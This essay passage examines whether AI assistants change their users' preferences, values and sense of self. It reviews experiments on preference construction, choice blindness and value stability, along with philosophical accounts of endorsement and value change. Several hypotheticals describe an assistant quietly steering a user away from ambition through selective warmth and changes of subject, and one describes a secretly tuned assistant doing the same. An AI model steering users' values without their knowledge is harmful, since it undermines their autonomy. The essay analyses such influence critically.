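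Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change*, complains that economists have largely ignored the subject. They have kept the assumption of fixed tastes partly because it is convenient, so its persistence is weak evidence that it is true.

### Preferences made when someone asks for them

Everything so far assumes that people have definite preferences before anybody asks about them. Psychologists have found many cases where this seems doubtful.

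Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. One pair contrasted a 99% chance of winning $4 (with a 1% chance of losing $1) with a 33% chance of winning $16 (with a 67% chance of losing $2). On average the two bets are worth almost the same. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play and later priced each bet separately. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should price it higher. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The researchers' explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

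The participants were male undergraduates, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. That makes it harder for an economist to argue that the undergraduates just weren't trying. Because the gamblers' preferences also reversed, it is hard to say which fixed ranking their tastes followed.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered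 an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Although the prices were arbitrary, the order of the students' preferences made sense, and nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

A defender of the stability view can therefore accept that the prices people will pay shift, and still hold that their ranking of the options stays fixed. The effect on prices may also be smaller than it first seemed. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated this kind of experiment with ordinary goods in 2012 and found very weak effects.

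Experiments on choice blindness come closer to what happens in a conversation. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and in the rest they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

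People might not care much about strangers' faces, but a similar trick also worked with moral opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. A hidden strip of paper reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed positions, and many argued for it fluently.

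In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such changes last. They secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people gave about political issues. Participants corrected only about half the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

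A week is short, and a view on a political issue is not quite a value, but the experiment is still hard to reconcile with Stigler and Becker's argument. The participants learned nothing about the issues, and no price or skill changed. A defender could correctly reply that they acquired a false belief about their own opinions. But if such a belief can produce a new opinion that a person goes on holding, it is very hard to distinguish changing a belief from changing an attitude.

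A more modest reading of all these experiments is the "discovered preference" view, which Jacobs traces to the economist Charles Plott. It holds that people have stable tastes but need experience to find out what they are. *Preference Discovery* describes how one of its authors assumed she would dislike celeriac, then tried it and liked it. On this view, an assistant that suggests new things helps its user discover tastes she already had. In some experiments participants make fewer inconsistent choices after practice and feedback, which supports the view, but in others the inconsistencies persist. Jacobs notes that nobody can refute the hypothesis unless its defenders specify how much experience is enough.

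Discovery is plausible for celeriac, which Ruth can taste as often as she likes, but less so for becoming head of department, which she can probably try only once. Jacobs suggests that a settled preference is worth the mental effort for choices a person makes often, while for unusual ones it is easier to work out a preference on the spot. If so, Ruth constructed her preference about the post when she needed it, over a winter of conversations with the assistant, and there may never have been a fixed ranking for the assistant to leave unchanged. Her liking for chemistry, or for her sister, is different, and none of these experiments shows that such attachments are open to change.

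### Whether it matters where a want came from

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith argued that as a society gets richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them as well. He called this the dependence effect. Producers create wants actively, through advertising, and passively, because people want what their neighbours have. Galbraith was responding to economists who justified ever more production by the wants it satisfies, which he thought was a poor justification if production also creates those wants. A community that made more goods and so wanted more might be no better off than one that made and wanted fewer.

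The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that most wants have a social origin, and thought people learn to want nearly everything except food, shelter and sex from seeing others enjoy it. But he argued that a social origin doesn't make a want unimportant. Hardly anyone would feel a need for novels if nobody wrote them, yet few people conclude that literature is worthless. Hayek also denied that a producer creates a want merely by contributing to it. Each firm tries to make its product attractive, but so do its rivals, and consumers also listen to friends and family, so no single producer determines what they want.

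Defenders of the stability view can't use this reply as it stands, because Hayek accepts that social influence changes what people want, which is most of what the weak shaping view requires. He denies only that this influence discredits the wants or gives producers control over them. If Ruth's conversations left her with a real love of teaching and no interest in promotion, he would rightly say that her love of teaching is no less valuable because it came from those conversations.

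His second point is about how much influence one producer has, and an assistant may have more than a soap company. Soap advertisements compete with each other, but Ruth talked to one assistant in private all winter, and rival firms had no chance to answer it. She also had her sister, her choir and her colleagues to talk to. How much they offset the assistant's influence depends on what she told them, and people often don't mention a plan to anyone until they have made up their minds.

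## The argument that a person has a core which outside influence does not reach

Some of the things Ruth cares about seem much more secure than her view of the headship. Few people would expect a winter of conversations to end her love for her sister. A defender of the stability view can therefore give up the claim that all tastes are fixed and argue more narrowly that each person has a core of commitments which outside influence does not reach. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what such a core might be.

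### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't want one. Her wish is a meta-preference (a preference about which preferences to have), which Frankfurt called a second-order desire. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou explain the idea in *The Intercepted Self* with Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and take it, but the willing addict endorses his craving, while the unwilling addict wishes it would go away. On Frankfurt's account, only the willing addict identifies with the desire he acts on, so only he fully owns it.

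Frankfurt later extended his account to commitments that people cannot bring themselves to abandon. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he discussed Martin Luther's supposed declaration, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it and did not want to become able to. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. In another example, a mother concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption, then finds that she can't go through with it. Unlike an unwilling addict, she would not want to be rid of her compulsion. Frankfurt thought that such limits on a person's will largely define who that person is.

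Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows:

1. A want is Ruth's own only if she endorses it.
2. Only Ruth can endorse her wants.
3. What she can endorse depends on commitments that she cannot bring herself to abandon.
4. An assistant may therefore stir desires in her, but it cannot make them her own.

This argument fits a lot of ordinary experience. Suppose Ruth installs a companion app and begins reaching for her phone at midnight. She is annoyed with herself every time, and after a month she deletes the app. It gave her a strong desire but did not change her values, which were her reason for deleting it.

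At most, the argument shows that Ruth's values and identity are safe from outside influence. Her basic preferences are not, since her craving for midnight conversation is already a new one, even if she disowns it.

### When the endorsement changes too

The second step is true only in a limited sense. Nobody can endorse a want on Ruth's behalf, just as nobody can fall asleep on her behalf. But a pill can make her fall asleep, and an assistant might lead her to endorse a want.

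Suppose that in September she likes the idea of running a department and approves of liking it, because she thinks teachers ought to be ambitious. All winter the assistant responds warmly when she talks about rest and blandly when she talks about her plans. By March she no longer likes the idea, and she is pleased about that. She would rather not be someone who wants to be in charge. The influence has changed her higher-order desire along with the lower one, so she has no objection to the change.

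Frankfurt held that how a person came to endorse a desire makes no difference to whether it is hers. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he allowed that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and maintained that this person would be responsible for acting on it. By that standard, Ruth's new outlook is fully her own. Frankfurt's account therefore can't show that an assistant is unable to make a desire someone's own, since the assistant could do so by changing what that person endorses.

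Other philosophers take such cases to show that a desire is a person's own only if she could accept how it arose once she learned about it. A defender of the stability view might adopt this condition and deny that the new outlook is really Ruth's. But Ruth would still have the outlook and still turn down posts because of it, so the defender would have changed only the description of what happens to her.

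An older objection, which Gary Watson made in 1975, is that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why second-order desires should have any special authority. If a second-order desire needs the backing of a third-order desire, that will need a fourth-order one, and so on. Volitional necessity offers a way to stop this regress, because a person who cannot bring herself to abandon a commitment does not need a further desire to back it.

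But people may still lose a commitment that they could not simply decide to give up, as happens when they fall out of love. Ten years before Luther refused to recant, he was an obedient monk who presumably could not have brought himself to defy the Pope. Reading and teaching the Bible did much to change him. If a text helped to replace one set of unshakeable commitments with another, it would be surprising if conversation never could.

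An assistant also seems better able than a feed to affect second-order desires. A feed mostly shows people things they may want, while Ruth discusses with her assistant what sort of teacher she ought to want to be.

### Which changes seem to make someone a different person

Psychologists have instead studied the core by asking which changes would make a person seem to be someone else. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant. They then rated the statement that the recipient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he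 had lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people leaned towards thinking that a man who no longer wanted anything was still Jim. They leaned the other way only for the man without a conscience.

Two of the other studies asked about many traits. In one, participants imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change. In the other, they imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change in him would alter his true self. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 (no change) to 100 (complete change).

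| Kind of trait | Pill (209 people) | Old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 61 | 62 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention span | not asked | 38 |
| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |

The remaining studies used supernatural stories. When 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving into a new body, they thought his moral traits were more likely to go with it than his memories or preferences. This pattern held whether or not they believed in souls. In each trial of another study, 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89% of the trials that included it, creativity in 47% and messiness in 6%.

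In the pill study, losing the wish to be a doctor scored 36 and losing empathy scored 64. Giving up a career plan would therefore do little to make Ruth seem like a different person. If her sister thinks she has become one, it is more likely because Ruth no longer feels she owes other people her help. An assistant could change many of its users' basic preferences without their friends seeing them as different people.

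Strohminger (2015), again working with Nichols, found a similar pattern in real illness, which is closer to ordinary life than the stories about pills and souls. They recruited 248 people through online support groups, mostly spouses, who were close to a patient with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly damages movement. In one question, participants rated the changes in the patient from 0 (superficial) to 100 (fundamentally changed who the person was). The average rating was 54 for ALS, 75 for Alzheimer's and 81 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree.

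The researchers then estimated the separate contribution of each symptom. Moral change contributed by far the most. With the other symptoms held equal, relatives who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported 0.73 standard deviations more change in identity. Language problems had a small effect (0.15 standard deviations). Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect.

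One weakness is that the same relative supplied both ratings, so a woman who felt she had lost her husband might also have rated him as less kind. It is also unclear what people mean when they say that someone is no longer the same person. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that such statements partly reflect beliefs about personal identity, but concedes that its design cannot completely separate these from judgements of mere similarity. That matters less for Ruth, since nobody doubts that she is the same human being.

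The dementia study shows that illness can change the traits people consider most central. But that illness damages the frontal lobes, and talking to an assistant does not, so the study leaves open whether conversation can change those traits too.

### The true self as something people believe in

Many people talk as if everyone had a true self underneath the visible one. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that when a character in a story changed morally for the better, participants tended to think his true self had emerged. They were less inclined to think so when he changed for the worse.

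Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three experiments with 803 Americans. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviewed the plan, they collected no data until it had accepted the protocol. Participants read about people who had changed, such as a parent or a police officer, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from the surface self (things learned from society or others) or from neither. Each participant saw four good changes and four bad ones, and on average attributed 2.7 of the good ones and 2.1 of the bad ones to the true self. The effect was about half the size of the original, with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of the remaining variation that the difference explains) of 0.20 instead of 0.39. For a boss, the pattern reversed, with 233 participants attributing the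 bad change to the true self and only 180 attributing the good one to it.

The second experiment concerned politics. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much a change came from a true self that had always been there. Some changes fit liberal values, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and others fit conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.1 on average and the conservative changes 4.9, while conservatives rated them 5.6 and 6.6. The effect was much larger than in the original, at 0.35 compared with 0.04.

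In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found this tendency to see the true self as good even among people with a low opinion of humanity. It was similarly strong in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

Many people believe in a true self, but Strohminger, Knobe and Newman argued in 2017 that it is an idea people have about one another, perhaps a useful one, and not a part of the mind. They noted that what people count as someone's true self depends on the values of whoever is judging. They also noted that the belief hardly responds to evidence, since people will say that a man who has behaved badly all his life is good deep down. A scientist can't use a concept that varies with the observer and that no behaviour could contradict. People may still have a stable core, but the popularity of the belief in a true self is not evidence for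 one.

The finding also makes some testimony about AI hard to use. If Ruth's sister thinks ambition is vulgar, she will probably say that the assistant has brought out the real Ruth. A colleague who admires ambition will say that it has changed her. They describe the same event differently because they disagree about ambition.

The belief might still protect people a little, even if it is false. Jason Riis and colleagues found in 2008 that people were more reluctant to take drugs to enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves, especially kindness and empathy. Someone who thinks of her kindness as her core may resist an open attempt to alter it. But she can't resist a change she doesn't notice, and the studies of the true self suggest that if she approves of a change, she may welcome it as a discovery about herself.

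### Becoming someone with different values

Several philosophers reject the idea that people have a core and treat changes in what a person most deeply cares about as a normal part of life.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can ask the vampires, who all recommend it, but their advice reflects preferences she doesn't have yet. She also can't settle the question by consulting her deepest preferences, because she is partly deciding whether to keep them. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become.

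A person can be unable to abandon a commitment that they acquired only recently. In Frankfurt's example, a mother cannot bring herself to give up her child, though she had no commitment to this child a few years earlier.

Being head of department might be a transformative experience for Ruth, since people sometimes discover that they love or hate authority only once they have some. If so, the assistant could affect her values without discussing them, as a cautious uncle could. Talking her out of applying would keep her from an experience that would have changed her.

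In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work at acquiring a value, such as a student who takes a music class because she wants to love music that still bores her. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, quotes Callard's description of the student's kind of reason for listening as having a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now" and another that only her future self will see fully. The student needs teachers and encouragement, but Callard says nobody can implant a love of music in her, because acquiring it is "not work someone can do for or to you".

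That remark is about who does the work of acquiring new values, so it doesn't support the idea of a protected core. Callard thinks people do acquire new values, with a great deal of help. Aspiration is also only one way for values to change, since a person can drift into caring less about her colleagues without working at it.

Callard's view also casts doubt on whether endorsement determines which wants are truly a person's own. Lang draws on this view and mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. On Frankfurt's account, Huck would seem not to identify with his sympathy for Jim, just as the unwilling addict doesn't identify with his craving. But most readers think this sympathy is the best thing in Huck, and it could be the beginning of a value he has yet to endorse. If so, what a person endorses today is an unreliable guide to which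 wants are her own.

Schiller and colleagues go further with a relational view, in which the self is always forming and parents, friends, language and tools all help form it. On this view, preferences arise from these relationships and do not exist before them. A person has no core that influence cannot reach, and an AI system she talks to every day also helps form who she is. Schiller and colleagues worry most about companion chatbots, which might predict or elicit a user's desires before she has formed them herself.

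They say a system might keep adapting to a person's changing desires and exploiting them to hold her attention, or it might keep serving her existing preferences until she finds it hard to notice that she wants something different. The second outcome, which they call the "essentialist self 2.0", is important because the person's wants would look perfectly stable. If the assistant's reminders kept Ruth interested in the headship when she would otherwise have lost interest by March, the assistant has shaped what she wants, even though her answers in September and March are identical. In a study that only checked whether users had changed, her answers would count as evidence for the stability view.

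The relational view is weak evidence about today's systems. Schiller and colleagues offer a framework and some possibilities, and they acknowledge that research on companions and desire is limited. If every relationship forms the self, then a relationship with an assistant does too, but so does one with a postman, and the theory doesn't specify how much each contributes. Schiller and colleagues do identify one real difference between an assistant and a friend. A friend sees Ruth from her own position and may be embarrassed for her or bored by her, while an assistant responds largely from within the perspective that Ruth supplies.

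### Which changes are legitimate

If values change anyway, it would be strange for designers of AI systems to try to prevent all change. Nora Ammann, who works on the philosophy of AI safety, takes a middle position, which she calls the Value Change Problem. She argues that human values are malleable, citing Paul and Callard among others. In her view, only some changes are legitimate, and AI systems can increasingly affect how values change. She concludes that designers should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. A change's legitimacy, for Ammann, depends on how far the person whose values are changing determines the process.

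The criterion handles easy cases well. If Ruth reads arguments on both sides, talks to two heads of department and concludes that she no longer values rank, her values have changed legitimately, even if the assistant found the arguments. If a company had secretly tuned the assistant to discourage ambition, the change would have been illegitimate, though the outcome might be the same.

Now suppose Ruth decides in January that her ambition is making her miserable, and asks the assistant to help her get rid of it. Every evening it praises her for whatever she did that had nothing to do with status, and it changes the subject when she mentions promotion. She knows roughly what it is doing and could stop at any time. By March her ambition is gone, and she is grateful.

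She chose the goal and the method, so the process looks highly self-determined. But it worked through praise and distraction, without giving her any reasons. Her freedom to stop also protected her less each week, because she was losing the ambition that was most likely to make her object. A criterion that comes in degrees provides no way to combine the January decision, which counts in favour of legitimacy, with the February evenings, which count against it. Ruling out every method that bypasses reasoning would be too strict, since it would also rule out a smoker taking a drug to end his cravings.

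Childhood also poses a problem for this argument. Small children have very little control over how they acquire their values, and few people think it is illegitimate to teach them to be kind. Yet as adults, they judge which influences to accept by standards they acquired in this way.

These cases make the criterion hard to turn into a rule that a machine could follow, as AI researchers have found when trying to write formal objectives for systems that change preferences. They don't show that the criterion is wrong, and any rival would probably face similar cases. Whether an influence is legitimate is also a separate question from whether assistants shape people. If Ruth would have kept her ambition without the assistant, then the assistant helped change what she wants, even if she freely chose to let it.

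### Whether an adviser should hold people to their old values

Designers of a personal AI adviser would have to take a position on this. Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she hopes to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a host offers her a meat dish, and the adviser reminds her that she hopes to be a vegetarian. She replies that she doesn't want to be a vegetarian at all.

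Lang gives three possible explanations. The adviser's models may have been wrong from the start, she may really have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value but disown it because it has become inconvenient. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values she began with, which could hold her to ideals she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever she says today, which could give her excuses.

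The last two explanations can be very hard to tell apart. In a case Lang takes from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, a user who believes in utilitarianism (roughly, that people should always do the most good they can) receives advice he finds too demanding and decides the theory is false. He may have learned something about ethics, or he may just not want to give up the money.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what the user felt when he heard the advice, whether he has met demanding standards before, and what is different now. It expects more justification for a change that is sudden, large and unexplained than for one that is small and easy to understand. Feeling that he has betrayed himself suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old ideal suggests that his values have really changed. If the answer remains unclear,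 the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

This is probably better than either extreme, but asking people for reasons also influences them. The choice blindness experiments suggest that arguing for a position can move a person towards it. If an adviser asks Ruth to defend her loss of ambition, it may help make that loss permanent, while asking her to defend her old ambition may revive it. Lang recognises that an adviser could alter the values it is trying to describe, and that a user who trusts it too much could make its mistaken descriptions come true. He recommends a cautious default style, and points out that advertisers, friends and families already influence people without offering the same benefits.

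Another weakness of his rule about justification is that small changes need little defence, so a long series of them could change Ruth's values greatly without ever prompting a serious question. Lang observes that values sometimes shift too subtly for anyone to notice. To detect this, an adviser would have to compare Ruth's values with those she held a year or more ago, and know how much people's values ordinarily change in that time.

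## How stable people's values and personality are when measured over years

Psychologists measure how fast values and personality ordinarily change by giving the same people the same questionnaire several years apart. Most studies of values use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has ten values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for the people one knows), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. He arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence) are opposite power and achievement (self-enhancement). Security, conformity and tradition (conservation) are opposite the values that favour novelty and independence (openness to change). One of his questionnaires describes different people, such as someone who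 likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and asks respondents how much they resemble each one. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average answer from their scores to measure how much they care about one value compared with the others.

Research on personality mostly uses the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood, the opposite of emotional stability) and openness to experience. These traits describe how a person tends to act and feel, so they are more relevant to identity than to values, though they capture identity only loosely. The people who judged whether Jim was still Jim cared most about his moral conscience, and only agreeableness comes close to that. Neither values questionnaires nor personality questionnaires would detect a basic preference as specific as Ruth's liking for the idea of running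 a department.

### Keeping one's place in the group

Evidence for stability usually comes from rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. A correlation near 1 means people have largely kept their places relative to one another, while one near 0 means their first scores barely predict their second.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. Across the ten values, the correlation between earlier and later scores averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Most people also kept roughly the same priorities. For three quarters of them, the correlation between their earlier and later rankings of the ten values was above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second.

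These correlations understate how stable values are, because people's answers vary even over a few weeks. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) cites an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks, and *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) cites about 0.90 over a month. Some of the apparent change over four years is therefore probably short-term variation in how people answer.

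*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review of 19 publications on 25 samples of adults, found moderate to high rank-order stability in their values, even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions. Values changed only a little, and seldom in the direction theory predicted.

Traits are about as stable. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, combined data on the rank-order stability of 178,503 people. Stability rose through early life but increased little after 25. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to 12 years and found rank-order correlations between 0.66 and 0.80. The plateau may not last into old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* found that stability declined after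 about 50 among 15,465 Australians, partly because of changes in health, though the evidence from 21,777 Germans was more mixed.

People's rank order on personality traits is much less stable over a whole lifetime. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared the traits of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error.

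These studies support a good argument for the stability view. Over four or ten years, people marry, divorce, change jobs and lose their parents, yet most of them keep roughly the same rank relative to other people. If these events hardly change their values, it seems unlikely that a few months of using an AI assistant would.

### Slow change in the average

Values nevertheless drift. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues found changes in two German panels. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, from about age 28 to 46. Their average rating of conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, while self-enhancement fell slightly. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered, so a study that compared only the first and last years would have missed that change.

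The other panel was representative and covered 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978. Their conservation score rose by nearly 0.4 points on a four-point scale between 1990 and 2016, which is more than half a standard deviation (the typical distance of people's scores from the average). But in this panel the score came from two questions, about the importance of a happy partnership and of having children. People who care more about having children as they get older have changed, but they haven't necessarily become more traditional.

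Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed a Dutch panel of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70 who answered at some point between 2008 and 2019. On average, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. At that pace, universalism would rise by less than a quarter of a standard deviation in eleven years. Benevolence, conformity and self-direction showed no overall trend, partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones.

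Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in scores came from differences within the same person over time. That half includes mistakes, moods and careless answers as well as real change, so it overstates how much people's values changed. Hedonism varied the most within persons, but it was also the only value they measured with a single question, which makes its score especially noisy. Differences between people in their steady upward or downward trends explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation in any value.

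Personality traits drift at a similar pace. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight panels with 166,971 people from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. These changes are substantial, but they are spread over 75 years. Replication Index's *open soep no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), a sceptical analysis of German data, found no significant change over that shorter period. The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because at the average rate even extraversion would fall by only about an eighth of a standard deviation in 12 years.

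People's values change with life events as well as with age. Bardi and colleagues measured the values of 135 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and asked which of 33 events had happened to them in between. A standard scale scored each event, from 20 points for a change of school to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals tended to change their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25, which leaves most of the change unexplained. The totals didn't predict which values would rise or fall, though people with higher totals changed more in how much they valued tradition, some valuing it more and others less.

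But in this study and three others, with German-speaking schoolchildren and British students, neighbouring values on the circle tended to become more important together, while the values opposite became less important. Random answers would not readily produce this pattern, so at least some of the change was real. The pattern also suggests that if Ruth had come to care less about achievement, she would probably care less about power too, and somewhat more about benevolence or universalism.

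### A shift that everyone shares

High rank-order stability is compatible with a large change in everybody. Suppose five teachers rate how much they value leisure, and their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A year later each scores two points higher, so the scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A correlation depends only on how far each person is from the group's average. The average was 3 and is now 5, so the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 both times. To get the correlation, we multiply each person's two distances together, add up the results and divide by a measure of the total spread:

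$$r = \frac{(-2)(-2)+(-1)(-1)+(0)(0)+(1)(1)+(2)(2)}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = \frac{10}{10} = 1$$

The correlation is perfect, although all five teachers have changed. The teacher who cared least about leisure now cares about it as much as the middle one used to.

The average can also miss changes. If the teachers who scored 2 and 4 had swapped scores and the others had stayed the same, the average would still be 3, and only the correlation, which would fall to 0.6, would show that anyone had changed. An assistant that pushed all its users towards leisure would change the average. But if it pushed each user further in the direction she already leaned, the average might stay the same and the ranking might barely change, so the effect would appear mainly as a wider spread of scores.

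Studies have found that people's traits and values can shift in the same direction while their ranking relative to one another stays fairly stable. In Atherton and colleagues' study, all five traits declined slightly, but people largely kept their rank. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports a larger change. Students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years of training, yet the correlation between their first and last scores was still 0.50. Among the 811 schoolchildren in Bardi and colleagues' first study, power and achievement became more important within nine months, while benevolence and universalism became less important. The correlations between earlier and later scores were still between 0.58 and 0.68, which researchers would normally take as a sign of stability.

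Values can also shift across whole societies. Bardi and colleagues describe research by Markku Verkasalo and others which found that security values became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level. Smallenbroek and Stanciu list studies which found that values changed after the 2008 financial crisis and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Most American adults use a language model in a given week, and a few companies supply most of the models, so any influence on values could reach much of the population at about the same time. If that influence shifted everyone's values equally, people's ranking relative to one another would stay the same, and a correlation of 0.8 between measurements taken years apart would not show whether the shift had occurred.

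Researchers could detect such a push in averages but could not easily tell where it came from. They would have to separate it from the effects of ageing, of belonging to a particular generation and of everything else that happened in the same years. Age is the current year minus the year of birth, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu left out the data from 2020 because they could not separate the pandemic's effects from those of ageing and generation. A technology that spreads through a country in three years poses the same problem, unless some comparable people go without it.

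A shared shift might not even show up in the averages. If a person rates her ambition by comparing herself with her colleagues, her rating will stay the same when she and her colleagues all become less ambitious together.

The age of the data also limits the defender's argument. The German data end in 2016 and 2017 and the Dutch data in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. They show how stable values were among people who had jobs, marriages, televisions and, towards the end, smartphones. This makes them a good baseline for judging the effects of AI assistants, but they don't measure those effects.

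### People who set out to change

Traits can also change much faster than they do with age. A 2017 meta-analysis by Brent Roberts and colleagues covered 207 studies that measured personality before and after an intervention, usually some form of therapy. Traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations in about 24 weeks, and the changes persisted at follow-up. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. By comparison, neuroticism in Wright and colleagues' panels fell by a net 0.40 standard deviations from age 15 to 90.

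Some of this gain may be recovery rather than change. People tend to start therapy when they feel at their worst, and a depressed woman may describe herself as more anxious and less sociable than she usually is. When the depression lifts, her answers return to normal. Roberts and colleagues found similar gains in experiments with control groups and in interventions outside the clinic, so recovery probably doesn't explain all of it.

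A trial by Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) is closer to the subject of AI because it tested a smartphone app with a digital coach. The 1,523 participants each chose a trait they wanted to change and used the app for three months. Some waited a month before starting and served as a control group. Participants who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

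Self-reports are a weak point, since anyone who has spent three months trying to be more organised has a motive to say that it worked. The researchers also asked friends, relatives and partners. These observers noticed the increases but rated them smaller, at 0.35, and the decreases they reported, at 0.22, were not statistically significant. Perhaps a friend can't easily see that someone worries less, or perhaps the participants were partly fooling themselves. Another weakness is that the control group waited only one month, so nobody knows how the participants would have described themselves after six months without the app.

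The trial is good evidence that adult traits can change, and that a phone app can help change them within months. It is much weaker evidence for the shaping view, because the participants had asked to change. A man who became more organised had wanted to be before he downloaded the app, so a defender of the stability view can say the app helped him get something he already wanted. The trial also can't show what happens to someone like Ruth, who asked for advice about a job and had no wish to become less ambitious. The participants' own effort may have been what made the coaching work.

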